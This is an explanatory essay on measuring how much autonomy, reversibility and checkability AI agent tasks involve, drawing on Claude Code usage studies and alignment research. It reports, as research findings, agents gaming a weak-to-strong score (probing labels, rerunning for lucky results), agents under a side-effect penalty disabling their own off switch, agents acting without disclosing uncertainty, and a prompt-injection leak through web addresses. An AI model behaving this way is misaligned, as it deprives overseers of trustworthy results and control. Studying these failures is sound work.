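In a February 2026 study of everyday use, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, was nearly five hours. The figures are compatible because METR's horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran, with users free to step in.

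The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that model capability can't be the only cause, and suggests that users were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work while the product improved. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

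Users who approve fewer actions in advance don't always supervise less. Experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The agent also stops to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic also examined tool calls by customers who build their own agents on its models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Anthropic suggests two explanations for this gap that don't assume complex tasks need more independence. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users,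 who tend to give the agent more independence anyway.

Claude rated the 998,481 tool calls in the sample from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it seemed to be acting independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
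| Routine checks that a system is running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Checking that a system is running and sending a reminder are very short tasks, but they score high on autonomy because nobody is watching when they happen. This has little to do with their length or difficulty. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample appeared to be irreversible.

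The study has considerable limits. It covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the tool calls come from software engineering. Anthropic couldn't link its customers' calls into whole sessions, see whether a person reviewed the work later, or reliably tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the riskiest groups were probably security tests. Work that takes more calls counts for more in the results. Claude made all the classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 87% and 67% are upper bounds. Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions and doesn't treat them as precise measurements.

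Better data would remove some of these problems, but the study would still measure how much autonomy the model was given rather than how much the task needs. Anthropic says the autonomy it observed comes from the model, the user and the product together. For example, a user who switches off approvals raises the observed autonomy without changing the task.

The number of actions per human instruction has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical instruction led to about ten actions, and occasionally more than 100. Novices' instructions led to about five actions and experts' to about 12, even for similar kinds of work. The number of actions is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution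 decisions (how to do it). When the agent took over nearly all of the planning, its actions per instruction rose to only about 16.

### Rating the system instead of the task

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* directly score the autonomy of systems rather than tasks. The first defines five levels by the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest, where the user can only switch the agent off. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

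The essay also proposes "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. Someone delegating a job would still have to work out which level the job needs.

For *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, three researchers read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for combining language models into agents. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can observe it. Much of this is visible in the code. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding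 whether to stop, or never. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 for the actions an application can take, because developers often add custom tools that are hard to assess. Reading code takes few resources and poses no risk, but it doesn't show raters how users and agents behave in practice. It is also unclear how to compare an agent that needs approval for every mouse click with one that tries several search tools before it needs approval.

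### Counting the human inputs a task needs

To measure required autonomy, researchers would have to restrict a system's independence and see when the work starts to suffer. A convenient measure is the fewest human inputs (instructions, decisions, corrections or approvals) with which the system still succeeds. This number is easy to misread. When an agent may run for as long as it likes, a low number shows only that it can work alone, whereas a low number from a system that has to stop after every few actions shows that the task needs little independence.

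The experiment therefore has to limit how many actions the system may take between inputs. Let $N(L)$ be the fewest human inputs, counting the initial instruction, at which the success rate still meets the standard when that limit is $L$. If people can supply at most $B$ inputs, the task's required autonomy is the lowest limit that still works:

$$A(B) = \min\{L : N(L) \le B\}$$

The table gives invented values of $N(L)$ for three tasks.

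| Limit on actions between inputs | Predict a protein's structure | Write the data-conversion script | Stop an attack on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a budget of five inputs, the required autonomy is 1 action for the protein, 10 for the script and 100 for the attack. Raising the budget to 30 inputs lowers the script's figure to 1, because a patient user could approve every action. The attack's figure stays at 100 because people are too slow. If each approval takes 30 seconds, 100 approvals take 50 minutes, and the attacker may have finished by then.

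On this definition, a task's length doesn't reliably show how much autonomy it needs. Speeding up a trading simulator, one of METR's tasks, takes a skilled human eight hours, but a developer with enough time could probably approve each change, so the system would need little autonomy. Restarting a failed server takes a minute, but if it has to happen while nobody is awake, the system must do the whole job alone.

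*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sketches a similar experiment called an assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required success rate, a user gets more involved in each round, first giving approvals, then feedback and so on, until the agent succeeds. The result is the least help this agent needs, so it scores the agent. To score the task, researchers could instead start with a limit of one action and loosen it until the work meets the standard within the budget. They would repeat this with several systems and keep the lowest result. This would still be only an upper bound on the independence the task needs, because a better system or clearer instructions might make it possible with less.

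The inputs need rules, or a "correction" could contain the whole solution. Researchers could limit the length of each input and record what it supplies. When Anthropic looked at why Claude Code stops, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or other access. Researchers can put a password in the starting materials so that the agent doesn't have to ask for it. A choice between approaches may depend on what the agent finds along the way, so it is better evidence that someone has to exercise judgement during the task. A score should also state whether the inputs came from a novice or an expert, because the person's skill matters.

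Such an experiment would take a lot of people's time. Reliably telling an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes about 80 runs under each condition. Three limits and four budgets make 12 conditions, or about 960 runs for a single task. At an average of ten inputs per run and a minute per input, people would spend 160 hours answering. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that another AI agent could play the user, which would take far less human time. But that agent would be making judgements the experiment is meant to leave to people, so researchers would have to repeat at least some of the runs with human users.

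## How can it be scored whether an action can be undone?

Reversibility is whether people can restore the state before an action, and how much time, effort or money that takes. A limit on how many actions a system takes between human inputs protects people only if they can still repair what the system did in the meantime. A person can discard twenty bad edits to a draft, but can't take back twenty bad emails sent to customers.

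### Getting back to the earlier state

The simplest definition gives a yes-or-no answer, counting an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it. Automated planning, the study of how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal, also has a stricter definition. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls an action uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence undoes it in every state from a stated set. Flipping a light switch is uniformly reversible because flipping it again always restores the earlier state. Making sure the light is off is not, because the dark room doesn't show whether the light was on before. Overwriting a file also erases the earlier state, so undoing it requires a record of the old contents.

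A yes-or-no answer ignores luck and effort. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore grade how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that a strategy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and the maximum is over all strategies. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. When $\gamma = 1$, $R$ is the probability of ever getting to $y$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that can be reached with certainty in ten steps scores $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. A state that no strategy can reach scores 0 in both cases.

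Subtracting $R$ from 1 gives a simple irreversibility score, but any permanent change gets the maximum, whether an agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

### How much is out of reach

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues designed as a penalty for AI agents in training, measures how much of what was reachable an agent has lost:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

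Here $s_t$ is the current state, and $s'_t$ is the baseline state it is compared with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. $S$ is the set of all possible states, and $|S|$ is the number of them. For each state $s$, the formula subtracts its reachability from the current state from its reachability from the baseline. Taking the maximum with 0 sets the loss to 0 for states that have become easier to reach, and dividing the sum by $|S|$ gives the average loss of reachability.

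Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, and nobody can mend them. That makes eight states, all reachable while every vase is intact. With $\gamma = 1$, breaking one vase puts four states out of reach and scores 0.5. Breaking two scores 0.75, and breaking all three scores 0.875. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one still scores 0.5, and breaking all of them scores almost 1. Breaking a hundred vases therefore scores less than twice as much as breaking one, because the measure counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which people's feedback could help to set.

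The choice of baseline, the state against which the agent's effects are measured, matters as much as the formula. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, the eaten sushi counted as a loss, so the agent took the dish off the belt. A baseline in which the agent never acts caused a different problem. An agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase before it reached the end of a belt and broke. Under some versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action avoided both failures.

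That baseline still needs a sensible definition of doing nothing. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats would add no penalty compared with that outcome. An unsafe action can also get a low score. With the baseline in which the agent never acts, agents under the penalty above disabled their own off switch, presumably because doing so made no state unreachable. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is feasible in a simulated room but not in a company's network.

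### What it costs to go back

For real work, the most practical measure is the time and money it takes to restore the earlier state or an acceptable substitute. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied users who change their minds while an agent is working, and split the cost into two parts:

$$\text{cost to undo} = \text{cost of compensating} + \text{work wasted}$$

Suppose an agent books a conference venue and then spends four hours, worth $50 each, on plans that only suit that venue. If cancelling costs $200, undoing the booking costs $400, because the $200 of planning is also wasted. A minute after the booking, undoing it would have cost only $200. The cost therefore depends on when somebody notices the mistake, which depends on check latency.

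Whether an action can be undone also depends on who does the undoing. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common fault in which a tool carries out an agent's request but the confirmation gets lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.54% of the test workflows when nothing went wrong, but recovered from the fault in only 46.72% of the trials they could complete. An agent that tried again often repeated the action, for example by charging a customer twice. A refund may be cheap, but somebody first has to discover the second charge. Commercial models showed a similar gap between doing the work and recovering from the fault.

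### Learning from which state came first

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to learn reversibility from experience without labelled actions. They took pairs of states from the same recording of an agent's behaviour and trained a model to predict which came first. The model easily learns that broken vases come after intact ones, because that order never varies. An open door can come before or after a closed one, so the model predicts their order no better than chance.

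For an action that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the score is the estimated share of pairs in which $s$ comes after $s'$. A share near 0.5 suggests that the agent can return to $s$, and a share near 0 suggests that it can't. If an action can lead to several states, the score is an average over them. In simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, agents that avoided low-scoring actions learned never to fail and caused no side effects, without access to the reward.

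The scores depend on what the agent happened to do. If it never moved a chair back, moving chairs looks irreversible. Someone also has to choose the cut-off below which an action is too risky. Later papers changed what is scored or how the score is used. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the probability of returning to a state within $K$ steps, while *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a classifier to detect irreversible states, as part of deciding when an agent needs human help.

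### Labels for language-model agents

Much of the work on language-model agents relies on labels instead. One likely reason is that learning the order of states takes many recordings, including recordings of destructive actions such as deleting a customer database, which companies won't repeat just to collect data. Asking a model to judge didn't work well at first. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), language models that are now old classified actions in phone apps, and their accuracy on the harder categories, including reversibility, ranged from about 23% to 67%. For *WebGuard* (2025), people labelled the risk of actions on 193 websites, and they could label an action "safe" only if a user could undo its effects immediately.

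Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Saving a version of some code |
| R2, compensable | A known step with a limited cost | Creating a database table |
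| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Changing database records without saving the old ones |

About 62% of the tools fell into R0 and 21% into R4. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, he agreed with 75, and nearly all of his revisions were to a higher class. The revisions often depended on whether an outsider might see the change a tool made and who could reverse it.

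*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules to score each action's reversibility from 0 to 1, with lower scores for actions that cause losses such as a cancellation fee. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.8. In simulated customer service for an airline, this raised one small model's average task score from 0.35 to 0.46 but lowered a stronger model's from 0.66 to 0.54. Task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. They don't measure how much harm the blocks prevented, so the experiment mainly measures how much the blocks hinder useful work.

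Other researchers build systems that undo an agent's actions. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its workspace to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping information from the failed attempt. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that systems that can reverse effects on the outside world, such as payments, are especially rare.

### Messages, secrets, backups and deadlines

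Whether a sent message can be undone depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting it doesn't make the readers forget it. They agree about the facts but differ on whether the state to be restored includes what people know. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible would be lower if a correction counted as undoing an email.

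For secret information, the stricter definition is right, because an apology doesn't make a leaked password secret again. Actions that look harmless because they only read data can also leak secrets. For example, an agent can read a private file and then leak its contents in the address of a web page it opens. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. A rule requiring approval before every write would have caught the harmful action in 18 of them. A rule that also treated web requests as risky once the agent had read data caught all 29, with only nine extra approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

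Deleting a file is reversible if someone has saved a copy, so the score depends on what happened before the deletion. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool saves whatever the undo will need before it acts. A copy isn't enough if other people have since edited the file. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file after a colleague had edited it erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the two versions kept that work when the edits were in different paragraphs, but a person had to decide when both versions had changed the same line.

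An action that people can undo for only an hour needs a check that takes less than an hour. Suppose reversing a wrong payment costs $10 within the hour, and the mistake costs $5,000 after that. If checks catch half of all wrong payments in time, the average one costs $2,505. If every check takes a day, every wrong payment costs $5,000, as if it could never be undone. An agent that doesn't report its doubts makes this worse. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where the search results left open whether another record also matched. In one version of the test, 12 of 13 agents acted anyway when the action was reversible, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

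### The same command in two places

The command to delete a database is harmless in a test copy that a script can rebuild in a minute. On the live system, it may destroy every order since the last backup, and customers can't buy anything until someone restores the rest. A single label for the command, whether "reversible" or "irreversible", would be wrong in one of the two places. The label "test copy" can also mislead if the copy is connected to the real email service, because sent emails can't be undone.

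Even closing a browser tab has no fixed score for reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a plain form, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, though they automated the browsers differently, so the browser may not explain the difference. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A useful score should therefore specify the action, the environment, the saved copies and the person or system with permission to restore them.

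### A thousand edits and one release

In one invented task, an agent makes 1,000 edits to a private copy of a program and saves each version. In another, it publishes the finished program, along with any customer records that someone has left in the files by mistake.

| | Edit the program | Publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 1 |
| Skilled-human time | 40 hours | 1 minute |
| Irreversible actions | 0 | 1 |
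| Cost of one mistake | $5 | $100,000 |
| Average cost if 1% of actions are mistakes | $50 | $1,000 |

The editing is far more demanding when measured by length, and only a capable system could do it alone. But publishing has 20 times the expected cost, and is the step that most needs a person's approval. Combining length and reversibility into one score hides this difference. If one agent does both jobs, only one of its 1,001 actions can't be undone, so averaging over actions makes the task look almost perfectly safe. Reporting the two properties separately shows that the agent could do the editing with little supervision and stop before publishing.

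### One score for a whole task

A task's reversibility, like its breadth and required autonomy, depends on the route the agent takes. An agent can often leave an email as a draft instead of sending it, so a task requires an irreversible action only if every successful route includes one. Krakovna and colleagues make a related distinction between avoidable effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room, and unavoidable ones, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

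Once the route is fixed, the most cautious method is to give the whole task the score of its worst action. Kang and colleagues score sequences this way, so a single irreversible step gives the whole sequence a 0. This prevents a thousand safe steps from hiding a dangerous one. But a task that sends one routine email gets the same score as one that wipes a hospital's records, and further irreversible actions don't lower the score. The rule also misses leaks like the one through a web address, where the danger comes from two actions together.

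Counting irreversible actions distinguishes one from a hundred, but it ignores how large each action's effects are, and an agent can lower the count by putting a hundred messages into one mailing. Zhai and colleagues use a related measure that is easy to calculate before the work starts, the share of a task's available tools that have no effect or an exact undo. They infer that if this share is $\rho$, a run of $n$ actions should include at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions whose effects can't be exactly undone. That holds only if the agent uses the tools without an exact undo at least in proportion to their number. With $\rho = 0.5$, an agent might take 99 reversible actions and send one email.

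Expected cost takes account of both number and size:

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_i p_i\,\big[q_i c_i + (1-q_i)h_i\big]$$

For action $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that it is a mistake, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone catches the mistake while it can still be undone. Undoing the action costs $c_i$, and leaving it in place does harm $h_i$. This score is the best of the three for comparing ways to do a job, but it is an average, so a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million scores the same as a certain loss of $1,000. Some harms also have no agreed price. And because $p_i$ depends on how reliable the agent is, a better model lowers the score even though the task hasn't changed. Someone scoring the task itself would do better to report $c_i$ and $h_i$ for the worst action and leave estimating $p_i$ to whoever chooses the system.

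None of these scores records when in the task the irreversible action happens. A person can check all the work before approving an action that comes last, but only the work done so far if the action comes halfway through. For example, a laboratory may have to use up its only sample before anyone can plan the next experiment.

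## How would real safety tasks be scored, and would two scorers agree?

Experiments that restrict a system and count its failures are too slow for someone who has fifty jobs to assign this month. A rubric, which is a set of written rules for what each score means, gives rougher answers in minutes. The rubric below is an untested illustration. It uses a task's length and reversibility as imperfect substitutes for required autonomy, which takes hundreds of runs to measure.

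| Score | Checkability | Breadth | Length (skilled-human time) | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can say what would count as success | Everyday knowledge | Under 6 minutes | Some effects are permanent and severe |
| 1 | Experts often disagree, and no test or proof can settle it before people rely on the answer | One field | 6 minutes to 1 hour | Some effects are permanent but limited |
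| 2 | Checking takes about as much expert work as the task, or decisive evidence takes weeks | Two neighbouring fields | 1 to 10 hours | Undoing it costs more than the task did, or needs outsiders' help |
| 3 | An expert can check it in much less time than the task took, and experts usually agree | Three neighbouring fields, or two distant ones | 10 to 100 hours | Undoing it costs less than the task did |
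| 4 | A program checks most of the standard within a day, but some wrong answers pass | Four or five fields, some of them distant | 100 to 1,000 hours | Saved records restore the earlier state within an hour |
| 5 | A program checks the whole standard within an hour and almost never errs | Six or more fields, some of them distant | Over 1,000 hours | Everything happens in a draft or copy that people can discard |

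A higher score means the task has more of the property. High checkability and reversibility make a task safer to delegate, while high breadth and length make it harder for a limited system to do.

Before scoring, the scorer writes down the task's goal, materials, permitted actions and standard of success, and names the verifier. The scorer rates breadth on the narrowest known route, and reversibility on the worst action in the most cautious route that still succeeds. A single checkability score hides differences in what checking requires. An audit that repeats the whole job and a six-week trial that takes little work both score 2, although the audit needs more staff and the trial needs an earlier start.

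### Six safety tasks

The scores below are judgements about typical versions of each task, with the verifiers available in late 2026.

| Task | Checkability | Breadth | Length | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a known flaw in a test copy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Prove that a program meets its specification | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Raise a score on a weak-to-strong training problem | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
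| Design a new evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Write a safety case for a release | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Respond to a live intrusion | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The materials for the patch include a working attack on the flaw, so a program can confirm that the attack now fails and that the ordinary tests still pass. Checkability is 4 because the program may miss a slightly different attack on the same flaw. The work requires only software security knowledge, takes a few hours, and is done on a disposable test copy.

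The proof gets the highest checkability score because a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can check everything the standard requires. The task draws on programming and logic, and for a program of a few thousand lines it could take a skilled person hundreds of hours. But the standard is the specification as written. If the specification requires users to enter a password but doesn't require that the password be their own, a program that accepts another user's password can still be proved correct. Deciding whether the specification captures what people want is a separate task, and would probably score 2 or 3.

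In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as humans may one day have to supervise models stronger than themselves. A program computes the score, but researchers have found many ways to raise it without solving the problem.

Suppose the new evaluation is meant to show whether a model could break into company networks. Staff can easily check that the test runs and that human experts can pass it. They will find it much harder to establish whether a low score means the model is harmless outside the test, and evidence may take months. The designers need to know computer security, machine learning and statistics. Staff run trials in an isolated network that they can rebuild from saved images, so reversibility is 4, provided the isolation holds.

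A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. It may draw on machine learning, security, statistics, biology, psychology and law. Experts can find faults in it, but they may disagree about how serious the faults are. No experiment can show before release that the argument overlooks nothing important. Writing it is completely reversible, since a draft harms nobody. If the task includes the release, reversibility falls from 5 to 1, or to 0 if the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to copy.

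During an intrusion, responders can soon tell whether a service is running again, but they may need weeks to learn whether the attacker has gone. They need to know security, networks, the law on notifying customers, and the business, including which services it can do without. Wiping an infected machine can destroy the only evidence of how the attacker got in. Waiting is also unsafe, because stolen data can't be recovered.

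On these scores, the first three tasks suit narrow systems whose work people check. The other three need either a broader system or a lot of human judgement, and for the safety case that judgement is hard to check.

### Research that people can test and research they can only argue about

The difference between checkability scores of 1 and 3 largely follows a distinction that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a precise measurement improved. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data, but further experiments or mathematics can settle many disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and much forecasting of the far future, they can only think and argue.

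The categories don't depend on the skill needed to do the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could evaluate it with mathematics and testable predictions.

Much alignment research is empirical in this sense. In one of Carlsmith's examples, models trained on insecure code became misaligned in other ways. In another, training against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what an agent is, or judging an approach that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith counts a safety case as at least partly conceptual because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. A topic can also change categories. Researchers discussed deceptive AI only in theory until models became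 capable enough for experiments.

He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work, because people have a good record of judging normal science. Their record with conceptual research is weaker, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy show. He would therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how people evaluate the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss them unaided can find them with an AI's help.

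Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an answer from judging the process that produced it. For example, a detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem clever enough to invent one. The rubric scores only how checkable the answer is, because judging the process depends on the system. Judging the process could still matter a lot in practice, especially for tasks with low scores.

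A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised an objection that bears on scoring. The reader had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both. The reader thinks one of the experiments rests on a false assumption about what it measures. Noticing this takes conceptual thought, so the reader concludes that normal science depends on conceptual work too. Carlsmith replies that his distinction concerns what happens after somebody suggests this explanation, and that an experiment can probably test it.

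The other objection is harder to answer. As with security flaws, people can usually confirm an omission that an AI points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that alignment research is not unusual in this respect, because developers face a similar problem when they ask an AI to suggest better model designs. That may be true, but the AI's claim is still hard to check, so a task whose standard includes "nothing important is missing" should score low on checkability in any field.

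### Giving a safety problem a number

The weak-to-strong problem shows what developers gain when they can turn a safety problem into "number go up" work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave it to teams of AI agents in 2026. The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. On the main dataset, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, after learning from the teacher's unreliable labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

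$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared findings on a forum. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Their best method scored 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000. The researchers report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time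 than inventing them would have. This is some direct evidence of a generator–verifier gap in alignment research.

The methods transferred to other data with mixed success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they applied the idea poorly, but also note that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

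The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but an automatic score that people have to check for cheating rates a 4 rather than a 5.

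Anthropic stresses that it chose this problem because it suits automation unusually well, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten common failures, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to harmful requests. For each failure, the agents tried to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden. A method's overall score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 0.

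The agents closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal). Their leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimizing for a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that generalized.

The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

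"Make this model less deceptive" would score about 2 for checkability. "Raise its score on these benchmarks without lowering its other scores" would score 4, but it is a different task, and someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks capture deception as it occurs in real use. Chen and colleagues point out that rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmark, and some failures may appear only after days of work, which makes each measurement slow and expensive. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations, which scores 2 in the table above.

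### Splitting a task

A task that scores badly may contain parts that score well. Here is one way to divide a safety case, with invented hours.

| Part | Hours | Checkability | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the ways the release could cause serious harm | 60 | 1 | 5 |
| Run the agreed tests | 200 | 4 | 1 |
| Analyse the results | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Examine whether the safeguards work as designed | 120 | 3 | 2 |
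| Combine the evidence into a judgement | 60 | 1 | 5 |

About three quarters of the hours are in parts that score 3 or more, so narrow systems could do much of the work while people check it. But the average checkability, weighted by hours, is 2.9, and the finished safety case still scores 1, because even an excellent analysis of the test results doesn't help if the list of harms leaves out the one that occurs.

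The other scores can't be added across parts either. The lengths of the five parts score 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, which total 17 on a scale that ends at 5. Each level stands for ten times as much work as the one below, so the scorer has to add up the hours, which come to 500, and look up the score for that total, which is 4. For breadth, several narrow parts can make a broad whole if each uses a different field. For reversibility, the least reversible part sets the score, so adding the release to the list would lower the whole task from 5 to 1.

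Errors compound across the parts, as they do across the steps of a long task. But a conclusion can also be wrong when every part is right. Suppose one team correctly finds that a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and another correctly finds that the model itself refuses 99%. One harmful request in 10,000 gets through if the two safeguards fail independently, but one in 100 does if the same cleverly worded requests defeat both. In the second case, multiplying the failure rates without checking for shared weaknesses would underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

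*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Some tasks have no clear criteria and are prone to systematic errors of human judgement, so mistakes will go unnoticed. People or systems may also combine correct results incorrectly. Splitting a task therefore adds the task of combining the results, which is often harder to check than any of the parts.

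### Moving a task on the scales

People can also change a task's scores by changing its materials or permitted actions. Responding to a live intrusion scores 1 for reversibility and 2 for checkability. An exercise on a copy of the network, with an attack planted by the examiners, scores 5 and 4, because staff can reset the copy and the examiners know where the attacker is hiding. A system that does well in such exercises hasn't shown that it can handle a real attacker, who may do something the examiners didn't anticipate. But if the response plan allows time, the system can try each step on the copy before a person approves it on the live network. This catches some mistakes early, but the live steps are still just as hard to undo.

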